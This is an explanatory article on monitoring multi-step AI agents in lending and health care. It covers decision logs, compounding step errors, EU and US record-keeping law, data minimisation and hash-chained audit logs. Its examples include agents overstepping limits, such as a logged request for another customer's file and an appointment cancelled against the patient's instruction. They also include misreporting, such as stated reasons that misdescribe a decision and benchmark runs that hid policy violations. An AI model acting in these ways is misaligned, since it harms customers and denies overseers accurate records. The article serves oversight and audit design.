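# Observability for multi-step AI agents in regulated environments: decision logs, escalation rates and drift alerts

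## Agent runs and why single-model metrics miss their failures

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses one action after another, such as searching a document store or calling another company's service, until it has completed a task. Lenders and health services have begun to use agents to check new customers' identities, decide on credit and renew prescriptions, work that used to pass between several employees. In these fields, a firm may have to show months later how it reached a decision about a particular person. Observability is the practice of recording enough about a running system to give that kind of explanation. The term comes from control theory, where a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state.

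Methods for monitoring deployed models predate agents, and most suit models that make one prediction per case. An agent makes many choices per case, each depending on the earlier ones, and a run can go wrong while all the usual metrics stay unchanged.

### One run of an onboarding agent

Take a hypothetical lender whose agent handles new applications for credit. It works through 100 cases a day and normally passes 20 of them to staff. Those numbers are close to a real deployment. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe the customer checks they automated for a US credit product. The older process, part rules and part people, took about 100 cases a day and a median of two to three days for each. With agents, roughly four in five cases finished the same day and the rest went to reviewers. (This is their account of their own system.)

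One application arrives at the hypothetical lender, and the intake system gives it the case identifier A-2071. The agent then does the following:

1. It reads the application and extracts the name, address, income and amount requested.
2. It retrieves the policy: it searches the lender's rulebook and picks the version that applies to this product.
3. It calls the credit bureau and reads the report that comes back.
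4. It checks identity, comparing the passport scan with the form and then screening the name against sanctions lists.
5. It decides, applying the policy to the facts and writing down its reasons.
6. If it is unsure, or if the policy demands it, it hands the case to a member of staff.

Several of these stages take two steps. For instance, retrieving the policy means writing a search query and then choosing among the results. The run has ten steps if we count each of these separately.

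A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the outcome. A *trace* is the linked technical record of all the steps in a run, and a *span* is the record of one step in it, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start, end and attributes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the trace up to step $t$ as

$$\tau_{\le t} = (o_0, (r_i, a_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{t}),$$

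where $o_0$ is what the agent saw at the start, $r_i$ its recorded reasoning (if there is any), $a_i$ its action and $o_i$ what came back. The agent picks action $a_{t+1}$ on the basis of its goal and the whole of $\tau_{\le t}$. So whatever the policy search returned is part of the input to every later step, right or wrong.

A *decision log* has a different purpose. It is the per-run record that a firm keeps as evidence of what the agent saw, did and decided, and under which rules. A firm can have complete traces and no decision log. Guda and colleagues had tool-call logs that were good enough for debugging, but nothing in them tied a call to the customer's case, so an auditor who started from a declined application could not get back to the documents behind it. They had to make every tool accept and pass on the case identifier. (What the law requires such a record to hold is a separate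 matter.)

### How firms monitor a single model

Suppose the lender also has an older scoring model that takes an application and returns a probability of default. Its engineers would monitor four things.

Accuracy compares predictions with outcomes, so it is useful only if the outcomes become known, and soon enough to matter. A loan may take a year to go bad, and a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

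While they wait for outcomes, engineers compare the distribution of inputs with that of a reference period. If applicants' incomes suddenly look different, the model may be working outside the conditions it learned from. The comparison needs a fixed list of inputs and a healthy reference period, and it is only a proxy for performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, makes the same point about shifts in a model's outputs, which are visible without outcome data but do not establish that performance has fallen.

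Latency (how long a response takes) and error rate (the share of requests that return an error code) come from ordinary software engineering. Both help detect failures that slow responses or produce errors. But as Naveed and colleagues point out, a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

These gaps are tolerable for the scoring model because it has one input and one output, and engineers at least know which component to examine when accuracy drops. An agent also plans, keeps memory, and chooses and uses tools. The review treats these functions as a separate layer because checking only the final response can miss loops, invalid tool calls, unfinished work, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer. There is little evidence on how well any of this monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach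 or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and nine evaluated it in live production.

### What those metrics miss in the example

Say the agent in case A-2071 retrieves last year's identity policy, which requires a second proof of address. Every later step then applies the outdated rule correctly. The bureau responds, the timing is normal, and the applicants look like last month's. Accuracy does not change either, because the customer sends the extra document and is a good borrower. Guda and colleagues had this failure in production. A superseded policy in the document store led their agents to systematically over-verify customers, and an internal audit found the problem.

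If an agent skips the sanctions screening, latency and cost improve, and the outcome is still nearly always right because hardly any applicant is on a sanctions list. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A patient asks an agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels first and then finds no slot. Each tool call returns a success code, so a conventional log check flags nothing.

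A server's success code only means that the server handled the request. If the agent reads a joint account's debts as the applicant's own and declines the loan, the call to the credit bureau still succeeded. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, yet completed every span from parsing the receipt through classification and policy check to payment. The mistake can also come at the very end of a run. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of calls to simulated web services. On chains of 20 subtasks, 169 of 219 failing runs had put the system into the correct final state and then returned a wrong or incomplete answer. These counts leave out two groups of tasks with chains that no model could pass. All but two of the 169 runs came from two of the nine simulated environments, so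 this failure is concentrated in particular kinds of task and the proportion probably doesn't hold generally.

An agent can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by approving an applicant who does qualify, but on an income figure it made up. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. It checked whether the agent's actions obeyed the policy, whether its statements matched the data it had retrieved, and whether it had done what it told the customer it had done. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes concealed a violation, depending on the model and the setting. The judge was GPT-5, a language model that was also one of the three agents tested, so the exact figures deserve some caution. A manual review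 of 131 cases also found distinct patterns of violation for each model and some flaws in the benchmark itself. The paper describes a list of tool calls and parameters as "structurally complete but semantically lossy", which is why ordinary logs miss these cases. The same applies to the lender, where such a log would show that the agent opened the policy but not whether the decision followed from it.

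Even the escalation rate, the share of runs that go to a person, can stay the same while the agent escalates the wrong cases. If the lender's agent misses five cases that it should escalate and escalates five that it should not, the daily count is still 20. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) shows how both errors can arise. It tested agents on 100 variants of simulated bank customer checks, sometimes as one agent and sometimes split into components that passed written summaries to each other. When a small open model (Qwen2.5-32B) coordinated helpers, 22 of the 26 relevant facts that it discovered disappeared from the summaries. A single agent lost none, because it didn't rely on summaries. Losing a warning sign kept a case from reaching a person when it should have, while losing a fact that cleared the customer sent the case to a person unnecessarily. A stronger but still modest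 model, gpt-4.1-mini, lost only 1 of 18 facts, and hardly any run in the study met the full standard for success, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current models.

### The arithmetic of ten steps

Let each step be right with probability $p$, and let a run have $N$ steps. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole run is right is $p^N$. For the lender,

$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

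The agent gets only about 20 of its 1,000 daily steps wrong, but about 18 of its 100 daily runs contain at least one wrong step. If it escalates flawed runs no more often than clean ones, about 15 of those 18 finish without a person looking at them. For 95% of runs to be fully correct, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Longer runs are more likely to contain an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a fully correct run drops below one half at 69 steps.

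The 82% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose we know only that each of the ten steps is right in 98% of runs. The share of fully correct runs could then be as low as 80%, if no two errors fall in the same run, or as high as 98%, if all the errors fall in the same two runs out of 100. The 82% figure is near the bottom of that range. When errors cluster, fewer runs are flawed, but each flawed run contains more errors.

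Real errors cluster, partly because some applications are harder (a short credit history, a name in two spellings) and cause mistakes at several steps. One error also makes others more likely, because the agent's next action depends on everything already in the trace. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an older coding agent whose file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Task difficulty may explain part of that gap, since failed edits are more common on hard files.

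Wan and colleagues could test the independence assumption directly because they had scores for each subtask alone and for the same subtasks in a chain. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the difference is an artefact of the grading. A chain is graded on its final result and the earlier steps that result depends on, so an agent can fail an intermediate subtask and still pass. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains made a median of only 14 calls. The rest of the difference plausibly comes from clustered errors, since a model that handles the early part of an environment tends to handle the later part too.

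*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of published agent failures, makes the opposite claim, that the chance of a long run staying free of error falls faster than a constant error rate predicts. It gives as one possible reason that agents rarely detect and undo an early mistake. That reason does not fully explain the faster fall. A constant error rate with no recovery gives exactly $p^N$, so for the chance to fall faster, steps must also become more error-prone as the run goes on. That could well happen in some tasks, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

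Agents sometimes correct their own errors. Duan and colleagues annotated 1,403 errors in agents' work on desktop programs and websites. The agents fixed 54.8% of the desktop errors and 32.8% of the web errors without outside help, taking a median of two and three steps respectively. If the lender's agent corrected its own errors at those rates before deciding, the share of runs that end with no uncorrected error would rise from 82% to between 87% and 91%.

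I would not bank on that range for a lender.

That range is probably too generous for this kind of work, because a superseded policy looks just like the current one, whereas a wrong click often shows on the next screen. Partial repair did not help much. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they fixed every error, 18.0% where they fixed only some, and 20.6% where they fixed none. Repairs also do not always undo the harm, since an agent that corrects one order cannot take back a change it made to someone else's. In a small benchmark by Wang, Pei and colleagues, agents that learned at the end that something was wrong raised the share of correct final results from 25% to 99%, but the share of runs free of unsafe operations stayed at 50%.

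In a small model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$, and a contaminated run recovers with probability $r$ or fails irreversibly with probability $b$. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 lifts the share of 100-step runs that have not failed from about 0.1 to about 0.6. These values are illustrative, but they show how strongly the failure rate depends on catching errors in time.

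The study examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of its two collections, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In a ten-step run, that is around step two, about where the lender's agent looks up its policy. In 72% of the failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, with no human check on agreement, and a sample of only failed runs cannot show how often agents correct their own errors. Still, the results suggest that traces already contain the evidence needed to catch many errors.

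### Monitoring, observability and five signals

Monitoring means watching signals that someone chose in advance, usually with a threshold for each, such as more than 30 cases going to staff in a day. Observability lets people investigate questions they didn't anticipate. For example, in March the lender learns that an old identity policy stayed in the document store for nine days in January. It needs to know which applicants were affected, which of them the agent declined, and whether the current policy would have changed the result. It can find out only if each run's record already holds the policy version, the facts and the case identifier. Wang, Pei and colleagues argue that observability for agents is still largely built for monitoring, and that it should also support finding causes and repairing failures.

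Rerunning a case does not replace a record of the original run. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (Moshkovich and Zeltyn, 2025) stresses that agents can produce different outcomes from identical inputs, and recommends that testers examine intermediate states and decision points as well as final outputs. The variation can be large. Wan and colleagues had each model try each task five times. Depending on the model, it passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but only between 42% and 86% all five times. Rerunning case A-2071 in March would show what the agent might do with the application, but not necessarily what it did in January.

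For the lender's agent, five signals cover most of what the older metrics leave out:

- Decision logs hold, for each run, what the agent saw, did and decided, and under which rules.
- Context utilisation is the extent to which the material given to the model affected its decision, for example whether the retrieved policy made any difference to the result.
- Attempted boundary violations are actions that the agent tried to take outside its permissions or policy, such as opening another customer's file, whether or not a control blocked them.
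- Confidence is a score meant to say how likely an answer or action is to be right.
- Escalation is the handing of a run, or of one decision in it, to a person.

Drift is a lasting change in any of these from a baseline. For example, the escalation rate might settle at 12% instead of 20%, or the agent might still retrieve a policy that no longer affects its decisions.

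## What laws and supervisors require firms to record

Of those five signals, only the decision log comes close to having its own legal basis. Laws in the EU and the US require firms to keep records for set periods, and a US lender that turns someone down must be able to give that person the real reasons. No legislator or supervisor covered below has set how many cases an agent should escalate or how far its behaviour may drift. If the lender in case A-2071 operates in both the EU and the US, it must follow several sets of rules that require somewhat different records.

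### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's general law on AI is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as in force, though many of its duties start later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The amendment moved several start dates but did not change the articles on logging, log retention and human oversight.

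The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. They fall partly on the *provider*, which develops a system or places it on the market, and partly on the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that builds its own agent is both. AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons counts as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Other agents are harder to classify. The Act exempts biometric checks that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and it excludes fraud detection from the credit category, so an agent that only performs customer checks may not be subject to the high-risk duties. An agent that renews prescriptions would be high-risk mainly if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale under product law.

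Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to any of these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
- letting the deployer monitor its operation

In case A-2071, the retrieval of a superseded policy would plausibly qualify, because a deployer needs to see that kind of event. But Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a database, and not for credit systems. Logs for biometric identification must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

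On a narrow reading of Article 12, complete traces would be enough, even without a decision log. On a broader reading, the Act requires traceability that suits the system's purpose, which for a system that makes credit decisions arguably includes the reasons for each decision. No court has ruled on the question because the duty does not apply yet.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation they already hold under financial services law. The words "under their control" could cause problems for a lender that rents its model, because part of the record of each call may sit on the supplier's servers. Under the amended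 Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and that agreement is a natural place to secure the logs.

Six months is the minimum, and a provider may need its logs for much longer. If a company builds a credit agent on its own general-purpose model and sells it to lenders, the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, oversees it. The Office can order the company to retain any data the Office considers necessary for an assessment, and it generally has five years from an infringement to act. A company that deletes all its logs after six months could face an investigation in year three with little evidence to defend itself.

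Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article creates a duty to escalate. In principle, an agent that never escalated anything could comply, provided that someone was watching it and could intervene. Outside remote biometric identification, the Act also does not expressly require firms to log each override, although a deployer would struggle to prove that its oversight worked without such a record.

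Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for that plan by February 2026. The European Parliament and Council replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers may therefore get the template only three months before the credit duties begin.

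### Later dates and unfinished standards

The start date of the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that this group includes credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards firms would use to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

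A system already in service before the date that applies to it stays outside these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model in the lender's agent seems likely to count as a significant change, and firms replace models often, so the exemption may not last long. This is an inference from the wording, and regulators could take a narrower view of what counts.

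When a deployer bases a decision with serious effects on the output of a high-risk system, Article 86 gives the people affected a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right became applicable on 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal technology. Applicants may not be able to make much use of it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027.

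Standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft that sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment in May as CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German engineering association VDE reports that this draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log and which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and that its drafters intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

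Neither text was final in June, when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described their progress. The vote on a final ISO draft usually takes about two months, so the international text could well appear before the European one. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption. If that date holds, firms will have less than six months to build to the standard. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which include the logging and deployer duties.

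The amended Act lists "agentic AI" under other emerging technologies, in a list of codes that describe what outside assessors are competent to assess. The entry does not affect what a firm must log.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The US has no general counterpart to the AI Act, but its credit law already requires more information about each decision than Article 12 will. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies to both bank and nonbank creditors. A creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses a consumer, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe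 the factors the creditor considered.

Because of the word "actually", the lender needs evidence about each decision. Suppose its agent declines case A-2071 because it could not match the passport to the form, then writes an explanation that attributes the decision to the applicant's income. The letter to the applicant would give a specific and plausible reason that is wrong. Statistics on how the agent treats applicants overall would not reveal the error, and a rerun might not either. The decision log also needs to show which facts changed the result, because the agent's own written reasons may not report them accurately.

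A lender can reduce the problem by using the agent only to gather facts and ordinary software to apply the credit policy. The software can then output the exact rule that the applicant failed. The agent may still have got a fact wrong, but the reason in the letter will be the one that decided the case.

Regulation B also requires creditors to keep records for 25 months after telling a consumer credit applicant the result, or 12 months for most business credit. These records are the application, any other recorded information the creditor used to evaluate it, and the notice giving the creditor's reasons. The bureau report is clearly covered, and the figures the agent extracted from the form most likely are too. It is less clear whether every prompt and intermediate draft counts as information used in the evaluation. A lender that deleted its American consumer credit records after six months,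 the EU minimum, would be deleting required records 19 months too early.

### US bank supervisors and the exclusion of agents

If the lender is a bank, its supervisors also look at how it manages its models. From 2011 the main reference was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on how to develop, validate and govern models. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance is expected to be most relevant to organisations with more than $30 billion in assets.

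The OCC's version of the same guidance is Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. So the hypothetical lender's older scoring model, which estimates the probability of default, is in scope, but the agent that decides what to do with the estimate is not.

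The agencies also announced they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have published one by early December 2026. In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that regulators were already questioning banks in writing and in conversation, but were not yet prescriptive.

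One reading of the exclusion is that it leaves a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents for themselves. State attorneys general seem to share the worry. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal agencies spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, and that the attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite.

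On the other reading, general risk management already covers agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, by the software vendor Roval AI, cites the sentence after the exclusion, where the agencies say they expect a bank's own risk management and governance practices to guide its controls for anything the guidance does not cover. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* likewise argues that banks must still deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners have tools they can use now.

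Excluding agents from the new guidance did not release banks from any legal duty. Regulation B, for instance, applies to an agent's refusals exactly as it does to a loan officer's. But banks still have no agreed description of what they should record about an agent. The OCC (2026) announced that failure to follow the guidance would not lead to supervisory criticism, even for the models it covers. Including agents would therefore have given banks an account of good practice but no enforceable rule.

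On 4 November the OCC (2026) filled some of the gap for its own staff by issuing a framework to help examiners evaluate "super intelligence", a term it takes from a recent executive order and uses for AI in general. According to a footnote, the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because Bulletin 2026-13 covers the rest. The framework's 16 components include performance monitoring, human oversight, and documentation and auditability. The OCC bases the intensity of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

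Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might document before deployment: the agent's purpose, the data and systems it may access, the actions it may take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. These details would also be useful in a decision log, because reviewers need a record of the agent's limits to identify attempts to exceed them. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no expectations or enforceable standards for banks, but a bank that knows what its examiner may ask still has a reason to prepare an answer.

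State supervisors are taking a similar approach. They oversee about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### Brokers, Singapore and health data

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, how to monitor their access to systems and data, and where to involve a person. The report creates no new obligations, but brokers' duties to supervise their business and keep records still apply.

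Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that firms limit an agent's tools and data in advance, choose checkpoints where people must approve an action, and monitor the agent after release.

In the United States, the Security Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) says that health providers, insurers and the companies that process data for them must have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. An agent that reads a patient's medication history before renewing a prescription works inside such a system, so the log should show what it opened. But the rule is about access to data, and a complete access log might not show why the agent approved the renewal.

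| Text | Who must comply | Minimum retention | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Providers and deployers | Six months | 2 August 2028 |
| Regulation B | Creditors | 25 months for consumer credit | Already in force |
| SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13 | Nobody (guidance, and agents are excluded) | None | 17 April 2026 |
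| OCC examiner framework | Nobody (a resource for examiners) | None binding | 4 November 2026 |
| FINRA 2026 report | Nobody (existing broker rules apply) | None of its own | December 2025 |
| Singapore framework | Nobody (voluntary) | None binding | January 2026 |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Health providers, insurers and their data processors | Six years for required documentation; unclear for raw logs | Already in force |

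### Whether any text sets a threshold

The binding numbers in these texts are retention periods and deadlines. None of the texts sets an escalation rate, a drift limit or a minimum accuracy for an agent.

The AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to choose their own numbers. Under Article 9, they must test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Under Article 15, they must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A deployer that monitors the system according to those instructions then has a baseline for comparison. Under both articles, the metrics and levels that the provider chooses must suit the system's purpose.

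The OCC describes a similar approach but does not require it. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may calibrate its metrics, thresholds and escalation to the consequences of an error, the agent's autonomy, how much its behaviour normally varies, and how fast it changes. The bank may look at average performance and at rare events that could do serious harm, such as a skipped sanctions screening at the lender.

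Leaving the figures to firms is defensible because the right escalation rate depends on the mix of cases. A lender with many thin credit files, for example, should pass more of them to staff. Firms could also meet a fixed rate simply by escalating harmless cases. But a lender that sets its own number has to defend it. If its rate falls from 20% to 12% and stays there, the fall breaches none of these texts, but an examiner can reasonably ask why the lender chose its alert threshold and what it did when the rate changed.

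### Full logs and data minimisation

The requirements described so far lead firms to record more, but data protection law limits what they may keep. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm may process only the personal data necessary for its purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. US bank examiners may raise the same concern. The Morrison Foerster summary includes data minimisation, retention and deletion among the privacy considerations, and counts logs and prompts as new data that a bank creates by using the system.

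Agents make the conflict worse because their traces repeat the same data. Each model call may include everything that came before it. If all ten steps in case A-2071 call the model and the trace stores every input in full, the applicant's form can appear ten times, and the passport scan and bureau report will also appear several times. A debugging tool that captures all of this by default creates a second customer database, often with looser access rules than the first.

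Under the GDPR, a firm can refuse a request to erase data that EU or national law obliges it to keep, or that it needs for legal claims. These exceptions cover only necessary data, so keeping ten copies of a passport is hard to justify.

*Redaction* removes or masks personal details before the log is stored. It works well for data that played no part in the decision, such as a photograph in a credit assessment. But it can also destroy evidence a reviewer needs. If the agent confused two spellings of a name during a sanctions check, a reviewer can't see the mistake in a log with both names blacked out. Redaction can also leave personal details in the log, because an agent may restate someone's income or illness in its free-text reasoning, where a filter that looks for fixed formats will miss it.

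*Tokenisation* replaces each detail with a token and keeps the key in a separate, better-protected store. The same token can stand for the applicant in every span, so an engineer can follow the case without learning who the applicant is. An auditor with permission can restore the name. For a firm that holds the key, the tokenised log remains personal data under the GDPR, so the duties on security and retention still apply.

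*Access limits* give each group only what its work requires. Engineers might see timings, tool names and tokens, while complaints staff see the full decision log for the case they are handling. The system should also record these lookups, because the log itself is sensitive.

Setting separate retention periods for different parts of a trace is probably the most useful measure, because the parts serve different purposes. The lender could store each source document once, under the case identifier, and have the log cite its version and digital fingerprint instead of copying it. For an American applicant, the lender would keep those documents, the extracted facts, the policy version and the reasons for at least 25 months. It could delete the duplicate copies in debugging traces after a few weeks, if they contain nothing else it must keep. In the EU, it would first have to check which parts of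 the trace count as Article 12 logs, because it must keep those for at least six months.

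## Formal work on decision logs

None of these laws lists the fields for a lender's decision log. Article 12 states the purposes of logging, and Regulation B calls for the factors that the creditor actually considered. A lender can choose the fields by considering how it would explain a case's outcome to an applicant, auditor or examiner. A field belongs in the log if the lender would have to guess at part of that explanation without it.

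### Fields and an example run

| Field | What a reviewer learns from it |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | Which application the event belongs to |
| Sequence number | The order of events, and whether one is missing |
| Time | Which rules and data applied at that moment |
| Agent and model version | Which software acted |
| Prompt version | Which standing instructions the model had |
| Retrieved documents, with version hashes | The exact text the agent received |
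| Policy in force | Which rules the agent should have applied |
| Tool call and result | What the agent asked for and what came back |
| Permission check | Whether the agent was allowed to do it |
| Confidence | How sure the agent was, by its own score |
| Escalation | Whether a person took over, and why |
| Decision and stated factors | The outcome and the reasons given for it |

The log needs separate fields for the retrieved documents and the policy in force because the two differ in case A-2071. A *hash*, a short code computed from the exact text, can identify the policy because changing a single character changes the code. A file name is not enough, since someone can overwrite a file and keep its name. The log also needs the prompt version because engineers can rewrite an agent's instructions without changing the model.

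Other researchers have arrived at similar lists. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, sensibly split the tool call into the call the model proposed and the call the software then ran. They also record hashes of the agent's own code, but no confidence score. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, includes confidence as one indicator of a decision's quality, but the lender needs it because its agent uses the score to decide whether to escalate.

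Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and searched for the relevant events. A text search for one safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a query on the corresponding field returned just the correct one. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so the test shows how separate fields help more than how much they help.

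The ten steps of A-2071 fit into eight events if a search and the choice among its results share one event. Each event also includes the case identifier and the agent, model and prompt versions.

| No. | Time | Event | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Application read | Hash of the form; name, address, income, amount |
| 2 | 09:14:05 | Policy retrieved | Identity policy version 4, with hash; in force: version 5 |
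| 3 | 09:14:07 | Credit bureau called | Permission granted; hash of the report |
| 4 | 09:14:11 | Passport compared with form | Permission granted; match |
| 5 | 09:14:13 | Sanctions lists searched | Permission granted; no match |
| 6 | 09:14:15 | Another customer's file requested | Permission refused; nothing returned |
| 7 | 09:14:18 | Decision | Ask for a second proof of address; factor: version 4 requires two; confidence 0.93 |
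| 8 | 09:14:18 | Escalation check | Not escalated; the lender's limit is 0.80 |

Event 2 already contains the error, and a program could have found it the same day by comparing two values. Event 8 records that the agent did not escalate. Without it, a reviewer could not tell such a run from one whose last record went missing.

### Hash chains

A log like this is weak evidence if the lender can quietly edit it. The usual protection is a *hash chain*, in which each entry stores a hash that covers both the event and the hash before it:

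$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the $i$-th event, $H$ is the hash function and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, describes a working version for agents' tool calls. It uses the standard function SHA-256 and writes every event in one fixed format, because the same event with its fields in a different order would otherwise produce a different hash.

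Suppose an employee deletes event 6, the refused request for another customer's file.

1. The sequence numbers now run 5, 7, 8, so there is a visible gap.
2. A verifier computes $H(h_5, e_7)$ and compares it with the stored $h_7$. They differ, because the log originally computed $h_7$ from $h_6$.
3. If the employee renumbers the last two events to close the gap, their contents change, and so do their hashes.
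4. If the employee also recomputes every later hash, the chain is consistent again, but its last hash is no longer the original $h_8$. Only someone who kept a copy of $h_8$ can tell.

So the chain does not stop someone who controls the whole log from tampering with it. But it means that protecting many records only requires keeping one short value where the employee cannot reach it.

The same outside copy is needed to detect when someone deletes the end of the chain. If the employee deletes events 7 and 8, the remaining six still have contiguous numbers and correct hashes. A crash can have the same effect. Shaw set a database to confirm records before they had reached the disk, then killed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, and every chain still passed verification.

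Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last event, which has no successor to expose them. Their full design combines every 100 events into one hash, the root of a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes), and publishes that root on a public blockchain. The tree also caught the changes to the last event. The published root was necessary to detect a fork, where an operator keeps two internally consistent histories and shows them to different people.

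The hypothetical lender logs 800 events a day, so it would publish eight such values daily. At the study's assumed fees for a low-cost network, publishing for 125 days would cost $2.30. Between publications, up to 100 recent events have no outside protection. A lender probably doesn't need a blockchain, though. According to the study itself, write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and a timestamping service may be simpler where both sides already trust the same auditor.

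Hashes cannot reveal that an event never reached the log. The logger assigns sequence numbers as events arrive, so if the call to the credit bureau bypasses it, the remaining seven events are numbered 1 to 7 and pass verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal for this reason. Hashes also don't ensure that an entry is true. If a faulty tool reports "no match" without searching the sanctions lists, the chain preserves the false result.

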